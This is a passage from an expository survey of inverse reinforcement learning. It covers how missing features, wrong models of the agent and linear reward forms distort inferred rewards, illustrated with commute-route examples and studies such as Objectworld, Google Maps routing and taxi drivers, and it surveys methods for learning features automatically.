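Bobu and colleagues then applied the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. They compared each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Pushing straight down, for example, efficiently brings a cup closer to the table. If a push is mostly sideways and brings the cup closer only incidentally, the person probably wanted something else. In recordings of 12 more people, confidence was significantly higher when the push concerned a listed feature. They used these recordings to estimate how likely a given push was to concern a listed feature, and made the robot learn less from a push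 when this probability was low.

Another 12 people tested the new method. They corrected a listed feature in two tasks and an unlisted one in the other two. The new method ended significantly closer to the ideal motion than a robot that learned fully from every push when the feature was unlisted, but the study found no significant difference when it was listed. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid drawing a false conclusion about something else, but it still cannot learn the right angle.

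The warning becomes weaker as the feature list grows, because a long list can explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues write that detecting an omission then takes many varied demonstrations. Low confidence also doesn't show whether the list lacks a feature or the person chooses in a way that the exponential formula doesn't describe.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how a missing feature affects learning by comparing a weighted sum of features to a neural network that can also learn from the raw state. Simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, with 20 demonstrations and corrections for each. When the robot had both relevant features, the weighted sum did better on one task, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the other two. When one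 feature was missing, the network did better on two tasks, and the methods did not differ significantly on the third.

### Errors in the model of the agent

The weights can also be wrong when the feature list is complete, if the observer misunderstands how the agent chooses based on its preferences. Suppose a driver's true reward is −1 per minute and −2 per turn, so A, B and C have rewards of −18, −15 and −16. The driver takes B on 70% of mornings and otherwise, out of habit, takes A twice as often as C, although A is worse. The observed shares are again 70%, 20% and 10%, so the maximum entropy model again estimates that a turn is as bad as 1.35 minutes, instead of the true 2. If B closes, a navigation app that uses this estimate will recommend A, although its true reward is 2 lower than C's.

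Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask which errors of this kind a learner can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. They judge the inferred reward by two standards: the weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The habitual driver's inferred reward meets the weaker standard on these three routes, since B comes out best, but it fails the stronger one because it ranks A above C.

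How much error a learner can tolerate depends on its model of the agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a learner that assumes the agent is optimal can tolerate no error. One that assumes each action's probability is exponential in its value can tolerate many kinds of error under the weaker standard, and one that uses the causal entropy model falls in between.

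The exponential model does well because the learner treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. If that is correct, the learner finds the optimal policy even if it is wrong about how often the agent makes each mistake. This reasoning applies only if the learner can give every state and action its own reward. With a short feature list, it may have to compromise between states, and can then get the best action wrong in some of them.

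The stronger standard allows much less error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under this standard, the only error the causal entropy model tolerates is a wrong noise level, which changes just the scale of the reward.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. Suppose a manager pays 3 today to save 1 in each of the next five years. With γ = 0.9, the savings are worth 3.69 today, which is more than the payment. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 values them at 0.97 and concludes that the manager must care at least 3.1 times as much about a unit saved as about a unit spent. Rust's weight on mileage for bus engines was similarly sensitive to the assumed discount factor. Skalse and Abate note that researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily.

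A learner can fail these standards by a little or by a lot, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error. They find that a very slight error in the model of the agent can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. These mathematical results show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong with real people or how large the typical error is.

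An observer can avoid the exponential formula by assuming only a limit on how badly the agent performs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. Each demonstrator adds a linear inequality that the reward must satisfy, so adding demonstrators can only narrow the set of possible rewards.

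For the habitual driver, let the penalty for a minute be 1, and suppose the observer assumes that the average trip loses at most 1 compared with the best route. The penalty for a turn is then between 0.68 and 2.6, which includes the true value of 2. If the observer assumes a limit of 0.5, the range narrows to 0.88 to 1.6 and excludes the true value, because this driver actually loses 0.7 per trip. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the pattern of mistakes with one about how much reward they lose in total, which can also be wrong.

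If the declared limits are correct, the method never excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that it can recover the full set of rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough. They also construct data on which a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both keep a fixed error, while the bound on their own method's error can be arbitrarily small. They chose this data to make the other methods fail, so it does not show which method is best on ordinary demonstrations. The set their method recovers also contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere.

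## What is gained and lost by keeping the reward linear?

The recovered weights can be misleading if the agent's reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, even if the observer has listed every feature the agent cares about and modeled its mistakes correctly.

### What a weighted sum assumes

A linear reward assumes that the agent trades each feature against the others at a constant rate. At the fitted penalties of 1.18 per minute and 1.60 per turn, a turn is as bad as 1.35 extra minutes, whether the trip is ten minutes with one turn or two hours with thirty. So a large enough gain in one feature makes up for any loss in another. A linear reward can't rule out an option absolutely, although a huge penalty can have nearly the same effect, like the 100,000 for sailing into the wind.

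A linear reward also depends only on the total of each feature along a path, not on how the feature is spread over the steps, because the reward of a path in any MDP is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Suppose a driver finds one long hold-up worse than several short ones, and the true penalty on each road is the square of the delay there in minutes. Four delays of 1 minute then have a total penalty of 4, and one delay of 4 minutes has a penalty of 16. A weight on delay gives both trips the same penalty, but a weight on squared delay would match this driver's penalties exactly.

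### A route that no weights can explain

Suppose the fourth route to work, D, now takes 11.5 minutes and has three turns. Another driver refuses any route with more than three turns and wants the fastest of the rest. This driver rules out A and takes D.

Let m be the cost weight of a minute and n the cost weight of a turn, where each can be positive or negative.

```
D beats A if   11.5m + 3n < 10m + 4n,   so   n > 1.5m
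D beats B if   11.5m + 3n < 13m + n,    so   n < 0.75m
D beats C if   11.5m + 3n < 16m,        so   n < 1.5m
```

The first and third conditions contradict each other, whatever the sign of m. Like route D, this route lies on the line between A and C when plotted by minutes and turns, so no linear reward can rank it above both. In general, a linear reward can make a route the single best only if it is at a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the routes.

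Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose this driver takes D every morning, and the observer assumes that the driver doesn't like minutes or turns. The best maximum entropy fit then gives D a probability of 29% and gives 44% to A, the one route this driver refuses. Without that assumption, the fitted rewards for both minutes and turns keep growing, but the probability of D stays below 37%.

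Adding a feature that indicates more than three turns fixes the model. With a penalty of 1 per minute, 2 for exceeding three turns and nothing per turn, the total penalties for A, B, C and D are 12, 13, 16 and 11.5. Any penalty above 1.5 on the indicator works, and the driver's choices don't limit how large it can be.

To use this indicator on a real road network, the observer has to add a turn counter to the state, because a road segment contains no record of the turns that led to it. The counter has five values, from no turns to more than three, so a model with 300,000 road segments would need 1.5 million states.

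### A fit with one lowest point

In maximum entropy IRL, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the learner obtains the weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. A linear reward makes this easier. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition: the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, whenever the reward of a path is linear in the parameters. In the notation used for the commute, the loss is

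```
log Σ exp( w·f(i) )  −  w·f̃
```

The first term is a smooth version of the largest of several linear functions, so it can only curve upwards. The second term is linear and adds no curvature. A learner that keeps moving downhill in small steps therefore can't get stuck at a poor solution.

A neural network has no such guarantee. In the smallest possible example, the reward is a × b × minutes and the learner fits both a and b. The settings (1, −1.18) and (−1, 1.18) give the same reward and therefore the same loss. Halfway between them is (0, 0), which gives minutes no weight and has a higher loss. The loss therefore has at least two separate low points. These two are equally good, but larger networks can also have low points with a higher loss than the best one.

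Fitting the weights can be a non-convex problem even when the reward is linear. The action-level rule depends on the agent's best future behaviour, which changes with the weights, so the loss can have several local minima.

The loss can also be infinite. If a road network has loops, the maximum entropy formula adds up infinitely many paths. Suppose every road leads to three others and each road has a reward of −c. There are 3ⁿ paths with n roads, and each contributes e^(−cn), so the sum is finite only if c is greater than log 3, or about 1.1. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, encountered this problem when rewards came close to zero. They prove that, for a linear reward, the weights with a finite loss form a convex set, so any point on the straight line between two such weight settings also has a finite loss. They still had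 to choose starting points and step sizes carefully.

Linearity can also save computing time. Barnes and colleagues merge a road with the next one if drivers can only continue onto it, and add their features. This introduces errors unless the reward is linear. For the driver with the squared penalty, two 1-minute delays add up to a penalty of 2 on separate roads but 4 after merging. Merging roads and splitting up the busiest junctions made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on route quality.

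### Tests that are hard for a weighted sum

A linear reward with a short feature list has few unknowns, so the learner should need fewer demonstrations to fit it. This helps only if some setting of the weights comes close to the agent's true reward.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) compared linear rewards with a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, which assumes that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The learner estimates rewards for a set of reference states and predicts the reward of any other state mostly from the reference states that resemble it. It also estimates how much each feature should count towards this resemblance, so irrelevant features lose their influence.

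One of their tests, Objectworld, is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. Cells near a colour 1 object (within 3 cells) have a negative reward, unless they are also near a colour 2 object (within 2 cells), in which case the reward is positive. All other cells have a reward of zero. With rewards of 1 and −1, and all four cases equally common, the closest weighted sum of two indicators and a constant is this:

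| Near colour 1 | Near colour 2 | True reward | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

This sum ignores colour 1, although colour 1 determines whether there is any reward. In the experiment, given 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Linear maximum entropy IRL also improved with more demonstrations but still did worse, even with an indicator for every distance to every colour. It had no feature for being near both colours at once.

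*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. For each state, the learner subtracts the visits it expects under the current reward from the visits in the demonstrations, then backpropagates the differences to adjust the network's parameters. A network with a single linear layer gives ordinary maximum entropy IRL. On Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do as well.

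Binaryworld is a harder test in which every cell is red or blue. A cell's nine features are its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. All nine cells count equally, so a weighted sum could only rise or fall steadily with the number of blue cells. The network learned this reward accurately. The Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations, because two neighbourhoods that differ in a single cell look alike but can have opposite rewards.

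These results show that a linear reward can fail badly, but not how often it does with real agents. Levine and colleagues say they chose their tests to be difficult for linear methods. They expect linear maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as their own method if good features are already known.

### Replacing the sum with a distance

In 2026 Rusu and colleagues returned to Objectworld with a nonlinear reward that has no more parameters than a weighted sum. The learner fits a point θ, with one coordinate per feature, and the reward falls with the distance d between the state's features and that point:

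```
R(s) = −½ d(φ(s), θ)²
```

In ordinary flat space, the reward −½‖φ − θ‖² is close to linear. It expands to φ·θ − ½‖φ‖² − ½‖θ‖². The last term is the same for every state, so it cancels when all paths have the same number of steps. The remaining reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a fixed penalty on their squares, and each feature still contributes separately.

Rusu and colleagues also measure the distance in hyperbolic space, which is curved so that the volume around a point grows exponentially with distance. The effect of one feature then depends on the others. Suppose there are two features, each with a preferred value of 0, and the curvature is −1. Changing either feature alone to 1 lowers the reward by 0.39. Changing both lowers it by 0.66, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 0.78.

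On Objectworld with 50 objects, both hyperbolic versions did better than the linear reward, the flat distance and a neural network, including on new layouts. The experiment did not include a Gaussian process, which had needed less data than a neural network in the 2015 comparison. With the hyperbolic reward, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex. The researchers limited the size of each step and left a factor out of the gradient to keep the fit stable.

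They then applied the method to people walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The 15 features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. The linear and distance-based rewards had 15 parameters each, and the neural network had 1,601. The version with a curvature of −4 predicted visitors' paths and final positions best. The result is promising for small datasets, but the researchers had only 26 recorded visits, of which they used 18 to fit the model and 4 to test it.

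They also argue that the hyperbolic reward shows which exhibits visitors treat as belonging together. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they measured how far the reward departs from the sum of the two exhibits' separate effects. They compared this with how strongly visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close to the other. The correlation was 0.52 for the hyperbolic reward with a curvature of −4, 0.21 for the neural network, 0.08 for the flat distance and −0.07 for the linear reward.

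The last two figures are not informative because a weighted sum and a flat distance have no interactions, so any correlation can only come from rounding errors. The hyperbolic model also has no separate parameter for each pair. The interaction between two exhibits depends largely on their individual parameters, so an exhibit with an extreme parameter will tend to interact strongly with many others. This may be why all eight of the strongest pairs include exhibit 3 or exhibit 12. A linear reward could represent each pair separately with a product feature, but that would require fitting 78 more weights to 18 visits.

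### Routes in Google Maps

The most informative comparison uses real trips and far more data. Barnes and colleagues fitted several kinds of reward to the same car and two-wheeler (moped and scooter) journeys in nine cities. The features of each road included predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the traveller's route. For the fitted rewards, it reports results from the team's own method, which considers all paths for a limited number of steps and only the best path after that.

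| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car | Two-wheeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A weight for every road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus segment weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

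For car trips, replacing the weighted sum with a network added 0.7 percentage points. With 360,000 test trips this is more than chance, but it is a small gain for 37 times as many parameters. The gain also varied with the fitting method, from 0.9 points with a Bayesian method to 0.2 with maximum entropy and none with maximum margin planning. On a second measure, the overlap between the predicted and actual routes, the two rewards were about equal, at 69.7% for the linear reward and 69.6% for the network.

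Giving every road segment its own weight added 3.7 points, five times as much as the network did. This reward is still linear, with one indicator feature per segment. In this dataset, then, missing information about particular roads was a bigger problem than the linear form. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 18 units, so a larger one might have gained more. The linear reward also benefited from a nonlinear feature, travel time, which a separate system had already computed from past traffic.

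The segment weights found the right route more often but gave very low probabilities to many of the routes people took. The average negative log-probability (lower is better) was 26.7 for the segment weights and 3.9 for the ordinary weighted sum. Adding the network brought it down to 2.9. The segment weights alone are therefore a poor way to measure how surprising a journey was.

### Reading and correcting the weights

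In a linear reward, a person can look at a weight, ask whether it makes sense, and change it. Barnes and colleagues examined the places with the largest segment weights. In Nottingham, they found a large positive reward on a road with a gate. The map marked the road as private because of the gate, which is never closed, so the weight offset a mistaken penalty rather than showing a preference for gates. In Spokane, they found a large negative reward on a segment that the map wrongly marked as open to cars. The weights were useful because each one identified a place that somebody could check.

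Weights are harder to check if they are supposed to describe what a person wants. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, used fitted weights to study how drivers in Shenzhen, China, change with experience. They divided the city into 1,158 cells and the day into 288 intervals, and modelled the search for passengers as a series of moves between neighbouring cells. The reward is a weighted sum of ten features:

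- four "profile" features, which are how often the driver visits the area, its distance from the driver's home, the time since the driver's usual start and the time until the usual finish;
- six "habit" features, which are the number of pickups in the area, the average distance and duration of trips from there, the traffic, and the distances to the railway station and the airport.

They fitted separate weights for each driver and each month, then compared the 200 drivers whose hourly earnings rose the most between July and December 2016 with 200 whose earnings hardly changed. In the improving group, the weights on pickups, trip duration and traffic changed significantly, but only after more than three months. Neither the profile weights nor any weight in the stable group changed significantly. This pattern is believable, since drivers can learn where to find passengers without changing where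 they live.

In *DHPA*, a longer version of the study, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) looked at whether drivers' weights had risen or fallen. Of the improving drivers, 62% had lowered their weight on pickups, which the researchers found reasonable because busy areas are crowded and trips there take a long time. One driver from the same group, whose earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour, had raised it. The researchers attributed this to the driver having learned to search where demand was high, and noted that one driver can differ from the majority. But if a rise and a fall are equally easy to explain, neither is good evidence that the interpretation is right.

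There are other reasons for caution. The first comparison tested ten features in each of five later months, so two or three of the 50 tests would probably look significant by chance. The longer version corrects for this, and the change in trip duration is no longer significant. However, it corrects for only six tests, on three features the researchers picked after seeing the first results. They also selected high earners because their method needs drivers who already behave almost optimally, but a driver whose earnings later rose by a quarter was probably not doing so in July.

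The most important problem is that a weight can change when the driver's preferences have not. Suppose a driver wants only to earn money, and learns over several months where the passengers are. The goal stays the same, but the driver searches differently, so the weights on pickups and traffic change. Earnings are not among the ten features, so the model cannot represent the constant goal. A driver who only becomes more consistent will also have larger weights on every feature.

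To trust such readings, an observer would first need to show that the weights stay the same when nothing has changed, for example by fitting two halves of one month separately. The weights should also predict trips that were not used to fit them. Comparing ratios of weights would separate changes in preference from changes in consistency. The observer could also simulate drivers who learn about the city but always want the same thing, and check whether the method wrongly reports new preferences. In Pan and colleagues' example, the driver put more weight on being near the station in December than in July, and the share of orders received there rose from 11.9% to 14.2%. This suggests that the weights summarise what the driver did, but it doesn't show why the driver did it.

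### Using the weights in a new place

Weights that perform well in the original environment may still fail in a new one. Levine and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. The driver was supposed to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The penalty for speed therefore depends on whether police are nearby, which a weighted sum of speed and distance can't express.

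On the original roads, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the linear method when both used indicators as features, but on new roads it was much better. The linear method had fit a combination of features that worked on the roads in the demonstrations, much as a dislike of turns can predict the same routes as a dislike of schools in one town but not in the next.

Preferences can differ between places even when the features are suitable. Barnes and colleagues fitted separate rewards for different regions of the world, and accuracy dropped when they used one region's reward in another. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could also arise because the same feature is correlated with different unlisted features in different countries. The segment weights can't transfer at all, because each applies to one particular road.

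### Who supplies the nonlinearity?

Defenders of linear rewards can reply that all these failures come from the choice of features. One indicator was enough to explain the driver who took route D. In Objectworld, the exact reward is −1 for being near colour 1 plus 2 for being near both colours, so adding a single product feature makes the reward linear in the features. In Binaryworld, two indicators are enough, one for exactly four blue cells and one for exactly five. The Gaussian process itself becomes a weighted sum, with one feature for each reference state, if the similarity measure is fixed in advance. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, a set of indicators, one for each state-action pair, can represent any reward.

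This argument is correct, but it depends on somebody knowing which features to add. In Binaryworld, an expert who realises that only the number of blue cells matters needs two indicators, while one who doesn't might need 512, one for each possible neighbourhood. Levine and colleagues make the same point about practical problems, where it is often hard to be sure that the listed features can express the reward.

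A slightly wrong feature can also be worse than none, because it may hide the failure. Suppose the observer of the driver on route D guesses that the limit is two turns and adds an indicator for more than two. With penalties of 1 per minute and 2 per turn, and a bonus of 3 for having more than two turns, the total penalties for A, B, C and D are 15, 15, 16 and 14.5. D has the lowest total, so the model fits. But it also wrongly predicts that this driver would choose a route with 12.5 minutes and 3 turns over one with 12 minutes and 2 turns. If the observer had required both the indicator and minutes to carry penalties, no weights would have fitted, and the mistake would have been obvious.

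The observer could avoid guessing the limit by including a separate indicator for every number of turns. The four routes have 4, 1, 0 and 3 turns, so each would have its own indicator. Such a model can explain any choice the driver makes among them, but those choices provide no information about a new route with two turns.

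## Can the features be found without choosing them by hand?

A weighted sum can represent almost any reward given the right features, so researchers have tried to automate finding them. Neural networks and the Gaussian process of Levine and colleagues learn nonlinear combinations of features, but the result is no longer a short list of weights. Most of the methods in the table below keep the weighted sum. All of them still need human input, and the table orders them roughly from the most input needed to the least.

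| Method | What a person supplies | What the learner works out |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching features | The list of concerns, and examples of each | A formula for each concern |
| Building from parts | Simple component features | Combinations of them |
| Reusing earlier tasks | Practice tasks with known rewards | Features that the tasks share |
| Selecting from a pool | State variables and a rule for generating candidates | Which candidates to keep |
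| Deriving features from the policy | A general form for the agent's policy | Features under which the policy could be optimal |
| Asking a language model | Demonstrations, a state format and sometimes a task description | The features, and sometimes the whole reward |

### Teaching one feature at a time

An expert may know that something matters without being able to write a formula for it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let a person show the feature to the robot instead. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature's value is highest, and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. The recorded movement is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to score any position, but the feature's value has to fall throughout the movement.

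A trace with 31 positions, the average in their experiments, contains 465 pairs of an earlier and a later position. A neural network φ learns to give the earlier one the higher value, using the formula

```
P( φ(s) > φ(s′) )  =  exp φ(s) / ( exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′) )
```

Training raises this probability for pairs in the right order. It also pulls the probability towards one-half for pairs of starting points from different traces, which should all have the same high value, and does the same for pairs of end points. The network's output then becomes one feature in a weighted sum, whose weights the learner fits to demonstrations or corrections.

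The researchers first taught a real robot arm six features themselves. Height above the table and distance to the laptop needed only about four traces each. A feature that penalised passing between two objects was harder to learn, and after ten traces the network had learned its general shape but not the details. The researchers had to train each network on positions alone or orientations alone, because a network given both picked up accidental correlations. A person therefore still had to decide which raw measurements were relevant.

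They compared the method with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations without being taught features separately. When the robot already knew two features and lacked one, teaching it the missing feature gave a more accurate reward than deep IRL at every amount of data. The team then tested the case where the robot knew no features, with rewards that depended on one, two or three. Their method used up to 10 traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while deep IRL used up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Both methods produced equally good motions when only height mattered, but teaching the features led to better motions for the two harder rewards.

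Twelve people new to the method then taught features in a simulator, using a mouse. Their features still beat deep IRL when the robot lacked only one feature, but had no reliable advantage when novices taught all of them. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because deep IRL learned from the researchers' own demonstrations on the real arm. The tests favoured the method in other ways, since the true reward was a weighted sum of the features being taught and the researchers told people which features to teach. With this method, the expert doesn't have to write formulas but still has to know which features matter. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people could trace something as abstract as comfort.

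### Building features from simple parts

A year before their work on Gaussian processes, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a large collection of simple components and let the learner combine them. It alternates between two phases:

1. Find a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
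2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about the components, and each group becomes a new feature.

This helps in Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects, where the effect of being near colour 1 depends on colour 2. A tree can test whether a cell is near colour 1 and, if so, whether it is near colour 2. This produces the features "near both" and "near colour 1 but not colour 2", and weights of 1 and −1 on them reproduce the reward exactly. The expert has to supply the two tests but doesn't have to know that the reward depends on their combination.

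Levine and colleagues compared how their method, maximum margin planning, and Abbeel and Ng's method drove on a stretch of simulated highway that they had not used for training. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) describe Levine's method as effective and its features as transferable, but note that it needs a model of the MDP and the agent's complete policy. Bobu and colleagues add that it does not suit continuous states and relies on hand-made components. If none of these components involves schools, no combination of them can represent a dislike of schools.

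### Reusing features from earlier tasks

People guess each other's goals quickly, partly because they know which goals are common. BASIS, the method in *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), gives a learner similar experience by having it practise several tasks with known rewards before it watches anyone.

1. While the learner practises, a neural network finds a set of features φ shared by all tasks, and a separate weight vector for each task, so that w·φ predicts that task's rewards.
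2. A second network learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that the learner can expect after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then w·ψ(s, a), just as the value of a policy is w·μ(π).
3. When demonstrations of a new task arrive, the learner starts from the average of the old weight vectors. It adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable, and leaves φ as it was.

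In one test, BASIS first trained on picking red, orange and green fruit as three separate tasks. It then learned from demonstrations by an agent whose preferences were 80% for red and 20% for orange. BASIS needed less than a third of the demonstrations to beat the final results of three other methods, but after 10,000 demonstrations its score was still 15 below the agent's 40. In a highway simulator, it kept to the agent's preferred lane about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best of the other methods.

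Practice accounts for only part of this advantage. On the fruit and highway tasks, a version without practice did at least as well as the three other methods, though it did poorly on a harder roundabout task. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to design practice tasks relevant to the agent's goal. In the fruit example, designing them comes close to writing the feature list by hand, because each practice task isolated one colour and the agent's goal was a mixture of them.

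### Selecting from a large pool

A computer can easily generate candidate features, but it needs a way to discard most of them. Baimukashev and colleagues start with every state variable, every square and every product of two different variables. For the four state variables of CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole, that makes 14 candidates. The statistical justification for including squares is that a learner that matches the averages of x and x² also matches the variance of x, which is the average of x² minus the square of the average of x.

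The scores for the candidates come from the maximum entropy model, in which the log-probability of a path is w·f minus a constant. If a feature matters, its total should therefore tend to rise or fall with the log-probability of the demonstrations. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates them:

1. It places a Gaussian bump on every recorded state and adds up the bumps, which shows how common each kind of state is.
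2. It multiplies these values along each demonstration to estimate the demonstration's probability.
3. For each candidate separately, it calculates an F-statistic, which measures how strongly the candidate's total is correlated with the log of that probability.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores and fits their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

The table shows the true reward, averaged over ten test runs, of policies trained on the fitted rewards. Pendulum and Acrobot are two other standard balancing and swinging tasks.

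| Task | State variables only | Hand-picked features | All candidates | Selected candidates | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −214 | −221 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 93 | 115 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −500 | −132 | −135 | −74 |

Selection made a large difference only on CartPole, where using every candidate feature failed, perhaps because some correlated with the reward by accident. On Acrobot, the selected features did far better than the hand-picked ones, but the resulting policy still took nearly twice as long to reach the target as one trained on the true reward. The researchers chose the hand-picked features by trial and error, so a specialist might have found better ones.

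Scoring the candidates one at a time can also discard a feature that matters. Suppose the learner observes 100 morning commutes, 20 on A, 70 on B and 10 on C. The correlation between turns and log-probability is −0.37, with an F-statistic of 16. For minutes, the correlation is 0.03 and the F-statistic is only 0.09, because the shortest and longest routes are both uncommon. Yet the fitted penalty is 1.18 per minute. If the learner dropped minutes and fitted turns alone, C would become the most probable route, at 37%.

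In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues extended the method to simulated walking and running robots. They added products of three variables, which makes 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 state variables. They also estimated the probability of each state given the one before it, since the first version would give a path and its reverse the same probability. They added some poor demonstrations and labelled them as improbable. They note that the scores ignore interactions between features, but that the weight-fitting step takes these into account. However, that step can't restore a feature the learner has already dropped.

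On a simulated walking robot, the selected features led to a score of 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-made features and 4,242 for the agent. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose true reward increases with distance and decreases with effort, the selected features led to a score of 5,514, compared with 4,991 for hand-made features and 6,806 for the agent. The method also did better than GAIL and AIRL, two adversarial methods that train a neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the learner's. Their networks had 609 parameters, while the rewards built from selected features had between 10 and 20.

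The fitted HalfCheetah reward has 12 terms. The largest weight, 1.59, is on forward speed, and a weight of −1.24 penalises rapid pitching. When the researchers doubled the weight on speed, average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, average speed fell to 0.09, although speeds varied a lot within each case. Other terms, such as 1.03 times one variable times the square of another, are harder to interpret. Anyone can read and edit the formula, but that doesn't mean it describes a concern the agent has.

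The expert no longer has to pick individual features but still chooses the state variables and how many of them a candidate feature can multiply together. Both papers used demonstrations from trained programs, so they do not show how well the method works with demonstrations from people.

### Deriving features from the agent's policy

The method of Metelli and colleagues needs no pool. They start by fitting a formula with adjustable parameters θ to the agent's choices. If the agent's policy is the best one that this formula can express, a tiny change to any parameter can't improve it, so the slope of its value with respect to each parameter is zero. This gives one equation per parameter:

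```
Σ d(s, a) · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θᵢ · Q(s, a)  =  0
```

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum is over all states and actions. The learner can estimate everything except Q, the value of each action. The equations are linear in Q, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Standard algebra produces a set of basis functions, and every solution is a weighted sum of them.

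To turn these functions into reward features, the learner subtracts from each function its average over the agent's actions in the same state. It then chooses the weights. Because the slope can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, the learner looks for a reward under which the agent's policy is a maximum and small changes to the policy lower the expected reward as much as possible. This resembles the preference for wide margins in methods that assume an optimal agent.

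In a simulated taxi problem with 100 demonstrations and two continuous control problems with 20 each, a new agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. This is useful for training machines, but learning speed does not measure whether the reward describes what the demonstrator wanted. The features have no names, and the learner calculates them only for states and actions in the demonstrations. In continuous problems, it estimates the rest by averaging over similar cases.

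The formula for the policy also determines which rewards are possible. If it has a separate parameter for each of the three routes, and the driver uses each route on some mornings, then, as before, the policy can be optimal only if all three routes are equally good. A less flexible formula allows more rewards, but somebody has to choose it. In the taxi problem, the researchers listed the four things the policy depended on: the taxi's location, the passenger's location, the destination and whether the passenger was on board.

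### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest features that are not combinations of the recorded variables, because its training text covers many kinds of tasks. Merker and colleagues write that recent models make it easy to extract relevant features from a description of a task. In their simulations, however, they wrote the list of features themselves, and the language model, GPT-5.2, only filtered it. Four of the eight features mattered, and the other four concerned an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. With this filter, the robot's targeted requests for demonstrations did at least as well as random requests in every condition.

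Filtering a list of features is easier than writing one. A language model that only filters can wrongly remove a feature, but it cannot invent one or supply one that the researchers forgot. A model that writes its own list can both leave out features that matter and invent ones that don't. If it omits the school on route A, the learner will wrongly assign the school's effect to the turns. The learner could give an invented feature a weight of zero, but the data may not lead it to do so. Suppose the model adds traffic lights to the commute, and routes A, B and C have 3, 1 and 2 of them. Penalties of 0.29 per minute and 1.07 per light, with no penalty for turns, reproduce the driver's choices exactly, even if the driver pays no attention to lights.

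Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the entire reward as a Python program, without a list of features or fitted weights. The search has three phases:

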